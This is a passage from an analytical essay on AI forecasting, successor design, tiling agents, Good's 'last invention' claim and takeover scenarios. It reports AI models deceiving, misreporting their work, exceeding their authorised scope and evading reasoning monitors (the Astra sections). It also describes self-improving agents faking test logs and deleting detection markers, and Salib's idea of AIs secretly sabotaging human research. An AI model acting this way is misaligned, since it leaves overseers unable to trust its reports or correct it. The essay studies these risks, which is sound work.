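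Other groups have erred in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a group whose forecasts were too high, in which people who expected machines to reach a high level of general ability before 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores. Moving every date forward or back is therefore not enough to correct the next forecast.

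A forecast can be useful even if it gets the date wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false one forecaster's estimate of a 60% chance that an OpenAI "o"-series model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. There are seven of these famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. A 60% forecast should fail four times in ten, so one miss doesn't refute it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model needed about 88 hours. If the proof is right, the event came less than a year late and from a different model, so it would have been reasonable to prepare for it in 2025.

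### What the next model will do

Errors about behavior can be worse than errors about dates, because a forecaster can get the direction wrong. When OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described the model as better aligned than its predecessor and better at staying within its authorised scope, which means doing only what the user has allowed. Anyone who extended the trend would have expected the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, to stay within its scope at least as well.

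*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release the model.

The same model had become more capable at complex tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it had improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the task is complete. In some cases it used outside tools and services even when doing so could be unsafe. In hindsight, these changes seem related, since a system that gives up less easily may also be less likely to stop at a boundary. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get the balance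 right. But OpenAI hadn't established the cause, and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to investigate.

This is a single, unusual case. Models that behave as their makers expected don't make the news, so we can't infer from the shelved release how often such forecasts fail. OpenAI may also have had unpublished doubts before the tests. But the case does show that a company planned a launch that its own tests then ruled out, even though it had full access to the model and its predecessors and a strong commercial reason to get the forecast right.

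However, although OpenAI couldn't foresee the behavior from the design, testing revealed it before the public could use the model. Developers also rely on testing to learn what a model can do. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in the first Astra model. OpenAI reached this judgment only after running internal evaluations, and was still unsure what the finished model could do.

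OpenAI also tries to forecast how a finished model will behave in use. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on predicting misaligned behavior by simulating the model's deployment on OpenAI's own coding traffic. Such a simulation could reveal problems that ordinary tests miss, but it requires a model that already exists, so it can't be used to predict how the next one will turn out.

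Forecasts about alignment are also harder to grade than forecasts of benchmark scores, where a miss is visible the same day. A reader who commented on a copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade the prediction that a model was aligned until something goes seriously wrong. A tendency to deceive could stay hidden through every test, and the prediction would then be wrongly counted as correct.

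This worry grew with the model that OpenAI did release in November, GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* goes point by point through OpenAI's safety document for the model. According to that document, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at getting around monitors that read its written reasoning. Test results predict a model's behaviour in ordinary use only if it behaves the same way in both, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during one.

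## Would a machine build a successor it could not predict, and would the successor share its goals?

OpenAI had full access to GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor but still needed tests to find out that Astra was more deceptive. A machine designing a more capable successor would be in a similar position. It would face Vingean uncertainty, because it would have to approve the design without knowing what the successor would do.

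The usual theory of rational choice has trouble with a successor that its builder cannot predict. To choose by expected utility, an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results for each option. If one option is to build a smarter successor, the standard calculation includes working out what the successor will choose. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces a paper by MIRI's Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, which argues that expected utility fails here because the agent cannot work that out. Fallenstein and Soares wanted a theory in which an agent can trust a smarter successor on general grounds.

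### Why an agent would try to pass on its goals

In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books and learns that an arsonist plans to change its goals so that it enjoys burning books. The agent judges this plan by its current goals, so it has a reason to prevent a change that would lead it to destroy books. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the same point about people. Few would accept a brain implant that raised their IQ if they knew it would also make them want to kill their loved ones.

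A successor with different goals would use its greater ability to pursue them, often at the expense of its designer's goals. A machine designing a successor therefore has reason to preserve its own goals in it. Bostrom called this aim *goal-content integrity* and thought it might matter more to a software agent than survival. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would have no reason to resist being replaced by a better machine with the same goal, because the replacement would make more paperclips.

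Omohundro allowed for exceptions. An agent might have goals about its own goals, like a person who wants to want less. It might be so short of memory that storing its goals is a burden, or it might gain from showing a rival that it has changed its goals and can't back down. Philosophers also dispute whether it is irrational for an agent to let its goals change. Even if the argument is right, it covers only what an agent would try to do.

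### Salib's reason for not building one

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that a machine that can't pass on its goals has good reason not to build a successor. People worry about machines more capable than themselves whose goals nobody can check, and a machine should worry about its successor for the same reason. Salib uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act, so the argument doesn't require machines to have feelings.

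His example is a paperclip machine, AI1, that is thinking about building a better one, AI2. AI1 could give AI2 a copy of its own *objective function*, the formula that scored its performance in training. But if the formula rewards each machine only for the paperclips it makes itself, AI2 becomes a more capable rival for the same steel.

AI1 could avoid this by using one shared score for both machines, but there is a deeper problem called *goal misgeneralization*. A system can learn to pursue something that coincided with the reward in training instead of what its designers wanted. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In a setting with twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected every key before opening the last chest.

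In the same way, AI1 might have learned to value bending metal into paperclip shapes. AI2, trained on the same score, might discover that casting is faster and learn to value casting. AI2 would make more paperclips, but AI1 would regard it as a failure. To pass on its actual goal, AI1 would first have to find that goal among billions of weights. People have the same difficulty when they try to align AI1.

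Salib also considers improvements that don't involve training a new mind. AI1 could make a million exact copies of itself, but if its goal is to maximise the metal it bends itself, each copy is a competitor. Large groups can also behave in ways that none of their members want, as companies and governments do. Running on faster hardware is safer, but Salib thinks it might require building a chip factory, which people would probably notice. Salib also thinks a much faster mind might develop different priorities.

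A machine that rewrote itself also could not count on undoing the change if its goals drifted. In a forum version of the paper, Salib points out that the altered machine would want to keep its new goals.

Whether a machine holds back from building a successor depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning the improved version. Salib works through all six possible orders.

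| Order in which the abilities appear | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves itself until it sees the risk, then stops to solve alignment |
| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves itself without stopping |
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it has solved alignment |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can do both |
| Alignment first, then the others in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can |

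He thinks the third row is by far the most likely, because easier problems usually get solved before harder ones. Most people can understand a film about a dangerous AI, only a few can advance machine learning, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while once AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If he is wrong and alignment is easier than improving AI, machines would have no reason to wait, but people would probably solve alignment soon too.

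An earlier economic model by Joshua Gans, *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), studied the same incentive. It assumes that an AI can't solve alignment and can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with narrower goals, such as accumulating power. Salib calls both assumptions contestable, and his version doesn't need either.

### Would the machine really refuse?

Salib's argument assumes a machine that cares about its goals, recognises the risk and is free to refuse. Even such a machine might build a successor. Suppose it can achieve 10 units of what it wants by itself, 1,000 with a successor that shares its goals, and none with one that doesn't. If the chance that the successor shares its goals is p, building it yields 1,000p units on average, so the machine should build it whenever p is above 1%. If the machine could already achieve 900 units by itself, p would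 have to be above 90%. The argument is therefore stronger for a machine that can already achieve most of what it wants than for one with little to lose.

Most machines might have little to lose by building a successor, since people tend to stop running old models when better ones arrive, as Salib notes. If a machine's owners will replace it next year whatever it does, it may prefer a successor it helped shape. Salib treats replacement as a reason for AIs to obstruct human progress, but it could equally be a reason for a machine to build its successor sooner.

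Today's systems already help to build their successors, and the work at Anthropic and OpenAI depends on that help. Salib was writing about systems that plan around their own goals and explicitly left out AI that people use as a tool, so this doesn't refute him. But it means that machines could take over much of the design of later machines without deciding that this is in their interest. Developers can also train a model to accept such work, and will give the work to models that do it, so a willing model would end up designing the successor even if most models refused.

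It is also hard to tell whether a model recognises a more capable AI as a risk to its own goals. Salib found that GPT-4 could readily explain why a more capable AI might threaten a less capable one. This shows that the model can follow the argument, but not that it has a lasting goal it would act to protect.

A machine that refused to build a successor would achieve little if others carried on. Salib thinks that AIs might cooperate better than people do, because they could show one another their code, or predict one another's choices if they are exact copies. He suggests that they could stop human researchers by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their programs or producing false results. He presents this as a way machines might prevent people from destroying themselves, but a laboratory whose machines can secretly sabotage its research has already lost control of them.

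*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since greater intelligence helps with almost any aim. It also suggests that an AI might get past Salib's obstacle by working out how to build a successor much easier to understand than itself.

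A cautious machine could still accept changes that leave its goals alone, such as faster code for running its existing weights, or more chips. Salib's discussion of hardware is mostly about factories and barely covers such software gains. If a machine accepted only these improvements, it would think faster but not better, which is Vinge's weak superhumanity.

### What the parent would have to prove

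The safest way for a machine to approve a successor would be to prove mathematically that the successor will serve the same goals. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this approach in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent *tiles* if it can approve a successor that uses the same standards, which can then approve another, and so on, like identical tiles across a floor.

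The obstacle comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. A formal theory is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements. *Löb's theorem* states that if a formal theory includes basic arithmetic and can prove "if this theory proves P, then P is true", it can already prove P.

Suppose a theory could prove that everything it proves is true. It could then prove "if this theory proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it could also prove 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true.

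Suppose a parent machine reasons in a theory T and acts only when T proves the action is safe. One of its goals is to build a smarter child that follows the same rule.

1. The parent can't list the child's actions in advance, so it has to prove a general statement, that every action the child takes will be safe. The entry *Vingean reflection* states this as a rule that agents should mention a successor's actions only inside quantifiers, meaning phrases like "for every action".
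2. The parent knows that the child will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
3. To conclude that the action really is safe, the parent needs the statement "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".
4. The parent would need this statement for every action the child might consider.
5. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every one of those actions is safe, including the disastrous ones.

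If T is consistent and some of the actions are unsafe, the parent can't approve the child by this route, even though the child uses the same standard the parent trusts in its own decisions. The parent could still approve a child that was only allowed to take actions the parent had already checked, but then there would be little point in making the child smarter.

A stronger theory can be used to prove that a weaker one is sound. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. A parent that uses T₃ can approve a child that uses T₂, which can approve a grandchild that uses T₁. The great-grandchild uses T₀ and can't approve anything that relies on T₀ or a stronger theory.

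A first machine using T₄₉ could approve a line of 49 successors, the number in the earlier example of Chalmers's argument. Each would be a better designer than the last but could trust less mathematics. Starting with a higher number would make the line longer, but it would still be finite.

### Ways round the obstacle

Simply letting machines trust their successors creates a different problem, which Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call the procrastination paradox. Suppose a machine has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. It reasons that its successor will either press the button or prove that a later machine will. Because it trusts its successor's proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed and leaves the job to its successor. Every later machine reasons the same way, so none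 of them ever presses the button.

A theory of successors therefore has to allow enough trust for a parent to build a child, but not so much that every machine leaves the work to the next. Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism* is a partial solution that uses an unspecified number, κ, to represent how many levels of trust remain. The parent has to prove that its action is safe whatever κ is, and the child then has κ − 1 levels. Since the proof can't depend on a particular value of κ, parent and child can follow the same written rule. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that some proof-based agents can tile in environments with a specific, simple structure, about which they can prove the necessary facts, but the real world is not known to be such an environment.

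Another approach replaces proof with probability. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presents Paul Christiano's method for giving a system beliefs about its own beliefs that are accurate to any precision short of perfect. Perfect precision would lead to a contradiction. Let G be the sentence "this system gives G a probability below 0.5". If the system gives G a probability below 0.5, then G is true, and a system that knew its own probabilities exactly would have to give G a probability of 1. If it gives G a probability of 0.5 or more, then G is false, and it would have to give G a probability of 0.

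- If the system gave G a probability of 0.3 and knew this, it would know that G is true and should give it a probability of 1.
- If it gave G a probability of 0.7 and knew this, it would know that G is false and should give it a probability of 0.
- It can give G a probability of exactly 0.5 if it can't tell whether the figure is exactly 0.5 or very slightly below.

This tiny uncertainty lets the system avoid the contradiction while trusting itself almost completely. But Fallenstein later found that an agent using this logic can still procrastinate.

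Scott Garrabrant and colleagues' *Logical Induction* (2016) goes further by dealing with *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one hasn't had time to work out. For example, the trillion-trillionth digit of pi is already determined, but someone who hasn't calculated it should give each of the ten digits a probability of about 10%. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, list logical uncertainty as a research problem alongside reasoning about successors.

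A logical inductor works like a betting market on mathematical statements. Its probabilities are the market's prices, and it adjusts them so that no reasonably fast betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a system learns to trust its future beliefs. Roughly, if it learns that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it already gives the statement a probability of about 90% or more. This is close to the kind of trust that a machine relying on proof alone cannot have, because of Löb's theorem.

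But the guarantees describe what happens after unlimited time, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The guarantees also concern the system's trust in its own later beliefs, whereas a successor with a different design might have accurate beliefs and use them for a different purpose.

Later work on tiling has the same gap between theory and practice. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* drops the assumption that an agent knows exactly which action its future self will consider best. It finds that an error in this knowledge adds to the final result without growing, which is encouraging because errors that multiply would quickly ruin any forecast about a long line of successors. But the agent still can't be sure of tiling unless, for every change it might make to itself, the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

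*Vingean Reflection*, notes on open problems from a MIRI workshop, says that existing solutions handle both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox but are "by no means satisfactory". It adds that the solutions' remaining flaws are harder to see because these example problems are already solved.

Real machines may never need such proofs. People trust doctors and bridges on evidence that falls short of proof, and a machine could trust its successor in the same way. However, according to a review published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, MIRI believed that the most natural forms of reliable reasoning would resemble logic closely enough to face similar obstacles, though the review notes that this summary doesn't quite capture the position. MIRI's view is plausible for a machine that wants near certainty over thousands of redesigns, but much less plausible for one that would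 accept a 95% chance.

The problem also becomes easier if part of the machine never changes. A comment under *Seeking Collaborators*, researcher Abram Demski's call for work on tiling agents, suggests assuming that the top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while everything below it becomes very powerful. The machine would then never have to approve a replacement for the part that approves changes. But the fixed part might eventually limit how far the machine could improve.

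### Proven rewrites and tested ones

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the *Gödel machine*, a self-improving machine that can rewrite any part of its own program, including the part that searches for proofs. While it works on its ordinary task, it looks for a proof that switching to a particular new program now would bring more reward than continuing to search for a better one. It switches only if it finds such a proof.

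This rule prevents the machine from accepting a small improvement that blocks a larger one, as long as its axioms describe the world correctly. But it also rules out any improvement whose benefit the machine can't prove, which would exclude nearly every advance in modern AI. For example, researchers trained larger language models without proof that they would write better code, and found that they did.

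Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues replaced proof with testing in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights and a program that gives it tools and instructions. It then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those with high scores and few children.
2. The parent examines records of its failed tasks, suggests a change to its own program and writes the new version.
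3. The system tests the child on programming problems.
4. If the child works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it isn't the best so far.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The agents improved their own tools for viewing and editing files, and began generating several solutions and choosing between them. Versions of the system did worse without the archive, or when the component that made the improvements stayed fixed.

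The failures are just as relevant to succession. Some agents claimed to have run tests they had never run, and wrote false records to match. The researchers tried to train this out with a score that used special markers in the logs to detect invented results. One agent got a perfect score without fixing the problem by removing the code that printed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone.

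The experiment also leaves goal preservation mostly untested. All the agents used the same language model weights, so a child inherited almost everything except its tools and instructions. Successors with newly trained weights could differ from their parents much more.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's scores on coding tests don't reliably show how much its descendants can improve. They therefore judge an agent by its descendants' results as well as its own. This confirms a gap in Good's argument, since a machine can be better at its work without being better at producing successors.

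Testing has a statistical limit too. After n tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a successor does something disastrous less than once in a million uses would take about three million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, which is hard to ensure if the successor can recognise a test.

Proof and testing can be combined. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes requiring a program to supply a proof with each change it makes to itself. The proof could cover a precise property, such as never deleting files outside one folder, while tests measure whether the change is useful. A separate checker that never changes could verify the proof, so the program wouldn't need to rely on its own reasoning. This could work well for file access, but nobody has a formal definition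 of "shares its parent's goals" that such a checker could use.

### Traits that pass through training data

Salib's machine struggles to pass on its goals deliberately, but language models can pass on traits without anyone intending it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the copy named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training.

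Dangerous traits also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

They also proved a simple version of the result. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and further training shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Let g list how much the model's output changes when each weight changes.

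1. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about g·d, which means multiplying matching entries of g and d and adding up the results.
2. Training the student to copy the teacher's output moves its weights by a small multiple of (g·d)g.
3. The part of this movement that points in the teacher's direction is proportional to (g·d)², which can't be negative.

With two weights, let d be (1, 2) and g be (1, 1). Then g·d is 3, and the student moves in the direction (3, 3). Multiplying the matching entries of (3, 3) and d and adding the products gives 9, or 3². Copying the teacher therefore brings the student closer to it even if the subject has nothing to do with owls. The proof covers only one very small training step, but the experiments suggest that the effect lasts through ordinary training.

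The proof assumes that the teacher and student share a starting point, and in most of the experiments the effect appeared only when they did. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher didn't reliably influence a student from the separate Qwen family. Simon Schrodi and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), traced much of the effect to a few places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Paraphrasing the data usually suppressed the effect.

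A parent machine that trains a successor from its own starting weights, on its own output, could therefore pass on traits that neither it nor its owners have detected. The effect is strongest when the successor's design has changed least, and a new architecture would probably prevent it. Flaws pass on as easily as goals, so the method would work poorly for a parent trying to pass on only its goals.

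### Giving the problem to the machines

If people can't follow the design of each successor, they could have AI systems do the alignment research as well. The Claude agents that studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one were an early example, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. A parent machine could not simply copy that setup, because it would need a way to score its successor's goals.

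In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer welcomes AI help with alignment research but thinks that fully automating it is close to a contradiction in terms. He argues that building the AI that does all later alignment work would be the last alignment work people do, and if they get it wrong, every later generation depends on a flawed starting point. He allows an exception for an AI that can faithfully simulate people and so keep consulting them, but nobody can build one now. A less faithful simulation would rely on a learned model of people, which might contain the mistakes it was supposed to correct.

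Conitzer also doubts that people could do this last piece of work well, because they don't agree on what they are preparing for. At a workshop in October 2026, his group tried to list conditions for starting recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks some members imagined a more powerful version of today's software, others machines that run factories and robots, and others minds whose concepts people can't grasp.

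People could stay involved by approving each new generation of machines, but Conitzer compares their position to that of a judge deciding on bail after an AI has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple system in a familiar setting, people would find it much harder to reject a superhuman machine's argument that its successor is safe.

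## Would the first superintelligence be the last machine humans need to invent?

Good's most famous claim is that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". If people can't judge a superhuman machine's case for its successor, they will also struggle to judge its advice on how to control the machine itself.

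Later writers often leave out the condition. Yudkowsky opened his 2013 study of the intelligence explosion with Good's paragraph but ended the quotation at "ever make". In his short 2009 essay *Superintelligence* (not the later book of the same title), Bostrom wrote that superintelligence would be the last invention people need because it would by definition be much better at inventing than we are. Bostrom's argument is a good reason to think people couldn't compete with the machine. But Good needed his condition because a machine could be better than us at inventing and still never invent anything we want.

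Good dropped the condition of docility in the same passage. He thought it more likely than not that the machine would both be built in the twentieth century and be the last invention people need. If he put the chance of building it at 80%, for example, he must have put the chance that it would be docile above 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. He gave no argument there for this confidence.

The condition is also close to circular, because people can rely on the machine's advice about control only if it is already docile. A machine trying to escape could give them faulty instructions. They couldn't check its advice as they can check a proof in Lean, because nobody has a formal definition of "under control". People therefore need at least one earlier invention: a way to build a docile machine or recognise one.

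### Need, contribution and control

Good's phrase could mean that people will no longer *need* to invent anything, because machines will invent whatever people want. It could also mean that people will no longer be able to *contribute*, because machines will do every part of the work better, or that people will no longer *decide* what anyone invents.

Good wrote only about what humans would need to invent, and the other claims don't follow from that. Machines could do all the inventing while people stayed in charge, just as a client who contributes nothing to an architect's plans still decides what to build. Machines could also take charge while people were still useful to them, since a factory worker can contribute a great deal without making any of the decisions.

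Good had made the claim about need six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He expected people to hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, after which nobody would have to work. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He wrote that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. On this view, the last big decision people made would be what aim to give the machines, which would then make most later decisions.

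Turing had already gone further in a 1951 lecture, saying that at some stage we should expect the machines "to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). His claim is about who makes decisions, and it could come true even if people never stopped inventing things.

### From survival to extinction

Good's 1965 paper began, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat says that people nearly always leave out this sentence too. He thinks Good saw so many threats, including the nuclear arms race, that he believed only better thinking could save us. Good had also seen machines help defeat Germany.

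In his 1962 essay, Good wrote that the machines would need to give useful political and economic advice to make up for problems they had caused themselves. He expected overpopulation if they eliminated disease, and unemployment if they designed cheap robots. Each invention can create a need for another, so people could stop inventing only if the machines kept solving the new problems as well as the old ones.

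Good's 1965 paper opened with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In a biography he wrote for a 1998 IEEE Computer Society award, he said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. Barrat got a copy of the biography years later from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant.

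The note is solid evidence of what Good believed at 82, but it contains very little argument. He changed his mind about whether people would stay in control of machines that design better machines, because he thought countries racing to build them wouldn't stop. He didn't take back his earlier reasoning about such machines.

### Could such a machine be a tool?

Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be our tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

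The comparison with rabbits is weaker than it looks, because rabbits did not build us or choose what we want, whereas people will build the first superintelligence and try to choose its goals. Greater ability also doesn't determine who serves whom. A surgeon knows far more than a patient, but the patient can still refuse the operation. However, the law protects the patient, who can also find another surgeon. Someone who refused a superintelligence's advice might have neither legal protection nor another adviser.

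The best outcome Vinge described makes the question of control harder. He hoped that people would become their own successors, and that those who chose to stay as they are would be treated kindly, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". In such a world, machines would invent whatever people asked for, and people would believe they were in charge. Good would be right that humans no longer needed to invent anything, but they would also no longer decide anything important, and they might have no way to discover this.

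AI companies face a version of this problem. *AI #196* (thezvi, November 2026) describes a debate about "Handoverism", which starts from the question of how people could build very powerful AI systems without handing over power to them. Some critics accused Anthropic of planning such a handover, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied at length. thezvi thinks the company has no plan at all. If nobody can find a way to keep control, people could choose not to build such systems.

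### Why should the first one matter more than the second?

The first machine that can design better machines is the last one people need to build. But if a rival laboratory finishes its own superintelligence a month later, the first machine has no special importance unless it can do something decisive in that month.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom argued that it might. He defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. His argument runs roughly as follows:

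1. One project reaches superintelligence before the others.
2. Its machines improve so quickly that a short lead in time becomes an enormous lead in ability.
3. The project, or the machine itself, uses this ability to stop its rivals from catching up.
4. It becomes a singleton, with no rival able to oppose it.

How much more capable a head start makes the leader depends on how fast the machines improve. Suppose two companies follow the same path and one is three months ahead. If ability doubles once a year, the leader is about 19% more capable than its rival (2^(3/12) ≈ 1.19). If ability doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable. If it doubles every week, three months allows about 13 doublings, so the leader is about 8,200 times as capable.

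Under exponential growth this ratio stays the same, but under hyperbolic growth it keeps rising. If the leader's ability is 1/x when the curve is x months from reaching infinity, the rival's is 1/(x + 3), and the leader is (x + 3)/x times as capable. The ratio is 1.25 with a year to go, 4 with one month to go, and about 31 with three days to go. Bostrom's argument is therefore strong if the intelligence explosion is very fast and weak otherwise, and the explosion's speed depends on the returns to research.

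A large lead also has to be usable. The United States tested an atomic bomb 49 months before the Soviet Union did but didn't use that lead to take over the world. Bostrom argued that a machine might have fewer reasons to hold back. Governments disagree internally, fear losing what they already have and often object to conquest on moral grounds. A machine with a single goal might accept a risky plan if the expected gain were large enough.

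A singleton could be a government that controls the only superintelligence. A few officials might then decide everything, leaving everyone else with as little influence as they would have under a machine singleton. Bostrom's case therefore affects the claim about control but leaves open whether any people would still have control.

### A surge with many machines

In the 1998 exchange about Vinge's essay, Sandberg listed the conditions under which a technology would give its first owner power over everyone else. No other technology could stop it, nor could simple methods such as hiding and infiltration. The owner would also have to detect every competing project, be far enough ahead to prevent it, and be willing to act even if desperate rivals might strike back. Nuclear weapons did not meet these conditions. Sandberg expected superintelligence to have competing projects and early prototypes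 too, so he thought it unlikely to give its first owner such power.

He also pointed out that advanced projects need specialists in many fields, which makes it hard for a small group to get far ahead in everything. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy. A superintelligence would weaken this argument, because one machine could learn many specialities and copy itself. But it would still need chips, power stations and factories that others own.

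More based his "surge" on the same dependence. He thought that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses used computers for decades before their productivity clearly improved, because they had to reorganise their work first. He therefore expected a few superintelligences to change the economy only a little, and millions of them to speed it up without a sudden break. The argument is good for factories and hospitals but weaker for software, because a company can copy software a million times in much less time than it takes to reorganise a business.

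Hanson argued for many systems rather than one in a 2008 online debate with Yudkowsky. He said that progress comes mostly from many small improvements spread across the economy, which companies buy, copy and leak. A project that refused to share would lose access to everyone else's improvements, so it would struggle to outgrow the rest of the world. Today's companies fit this description fairly well. Amodei wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. But gaps this small would protect people from a singleton only if the machines improved slowly.

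People might also lose control if there were many machines. A company that waits for a person to approve every decision might lose business to one that lets its machines decide. Each company could then hand over more decisions without any machine seizing power. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that the transition would be pivotal whether it was "abrupt and singular, or more gradual and multi-polar".

### Would people have anything left to contribute?

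Economists have an old argument that people could still be useful even if machines were better at everything. It depends on *comparative advantage*, the ability to do a task while giving up less of something else than others would.

Suppose a machine can produce 100 designs or check 1,000 forms in an hour, while a person can produce one design or check 50 forms. The person is worse at both. But if the person spends the hour checking forms, the machine saves three minutes, enough time to produce five designs, whereas the person could have produced only one. Sandberg used the same principle in 1998 to argue that an advanced group would still gain from trading with a less advanced one.

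Under this argument, people would still have useful work, but it wouldn't be inventing. In the example, they help most by leaving the designing to the machine. The argument also assumes that machine time is scarce, and it doesn't guarantee good pay. If an hour of machine time costs $10 and a machine can check 50 forms for 50 cents, nobody would pay a person more than 50 cents for the hour it takes them to check the same forms. Vinge expected a posthuman world to have plenty of uses for minds of about human ability, but he thought that machines might fill those roles too.

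In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo studies a world in which computers can do all economically valuable work. He calls work *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep growing without it, and *accessory* otherwise. As computing power grows, machines take over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the accessory work. Research would presumably be bottleneck work, and live theatre might be accessory.

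In Restrepo's model, wages stay above zero and approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, while workers' share of income approaches zero. In a simplified version, suppose equal amounts of work earn the same pay. If machines do 99 times as much work as people, people earn 1% of the total. If machines do 9,999 times as much, people earn 0.01%. People could still contribute at that point, but the economy would lose only 0.01% of its output if they all stopped working.

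The Stanford economist Charles Jones has emphasised *weak links*, tasks that slow down everything else. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so that doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another. If machines make a share s of the work free and instant, and nothing else changes, output rises at most by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Automating 2% of the work would raise output by about 2%, automating half would double it, and automating 99% would multiply it by 100, with the remaining 1% as the only limit.

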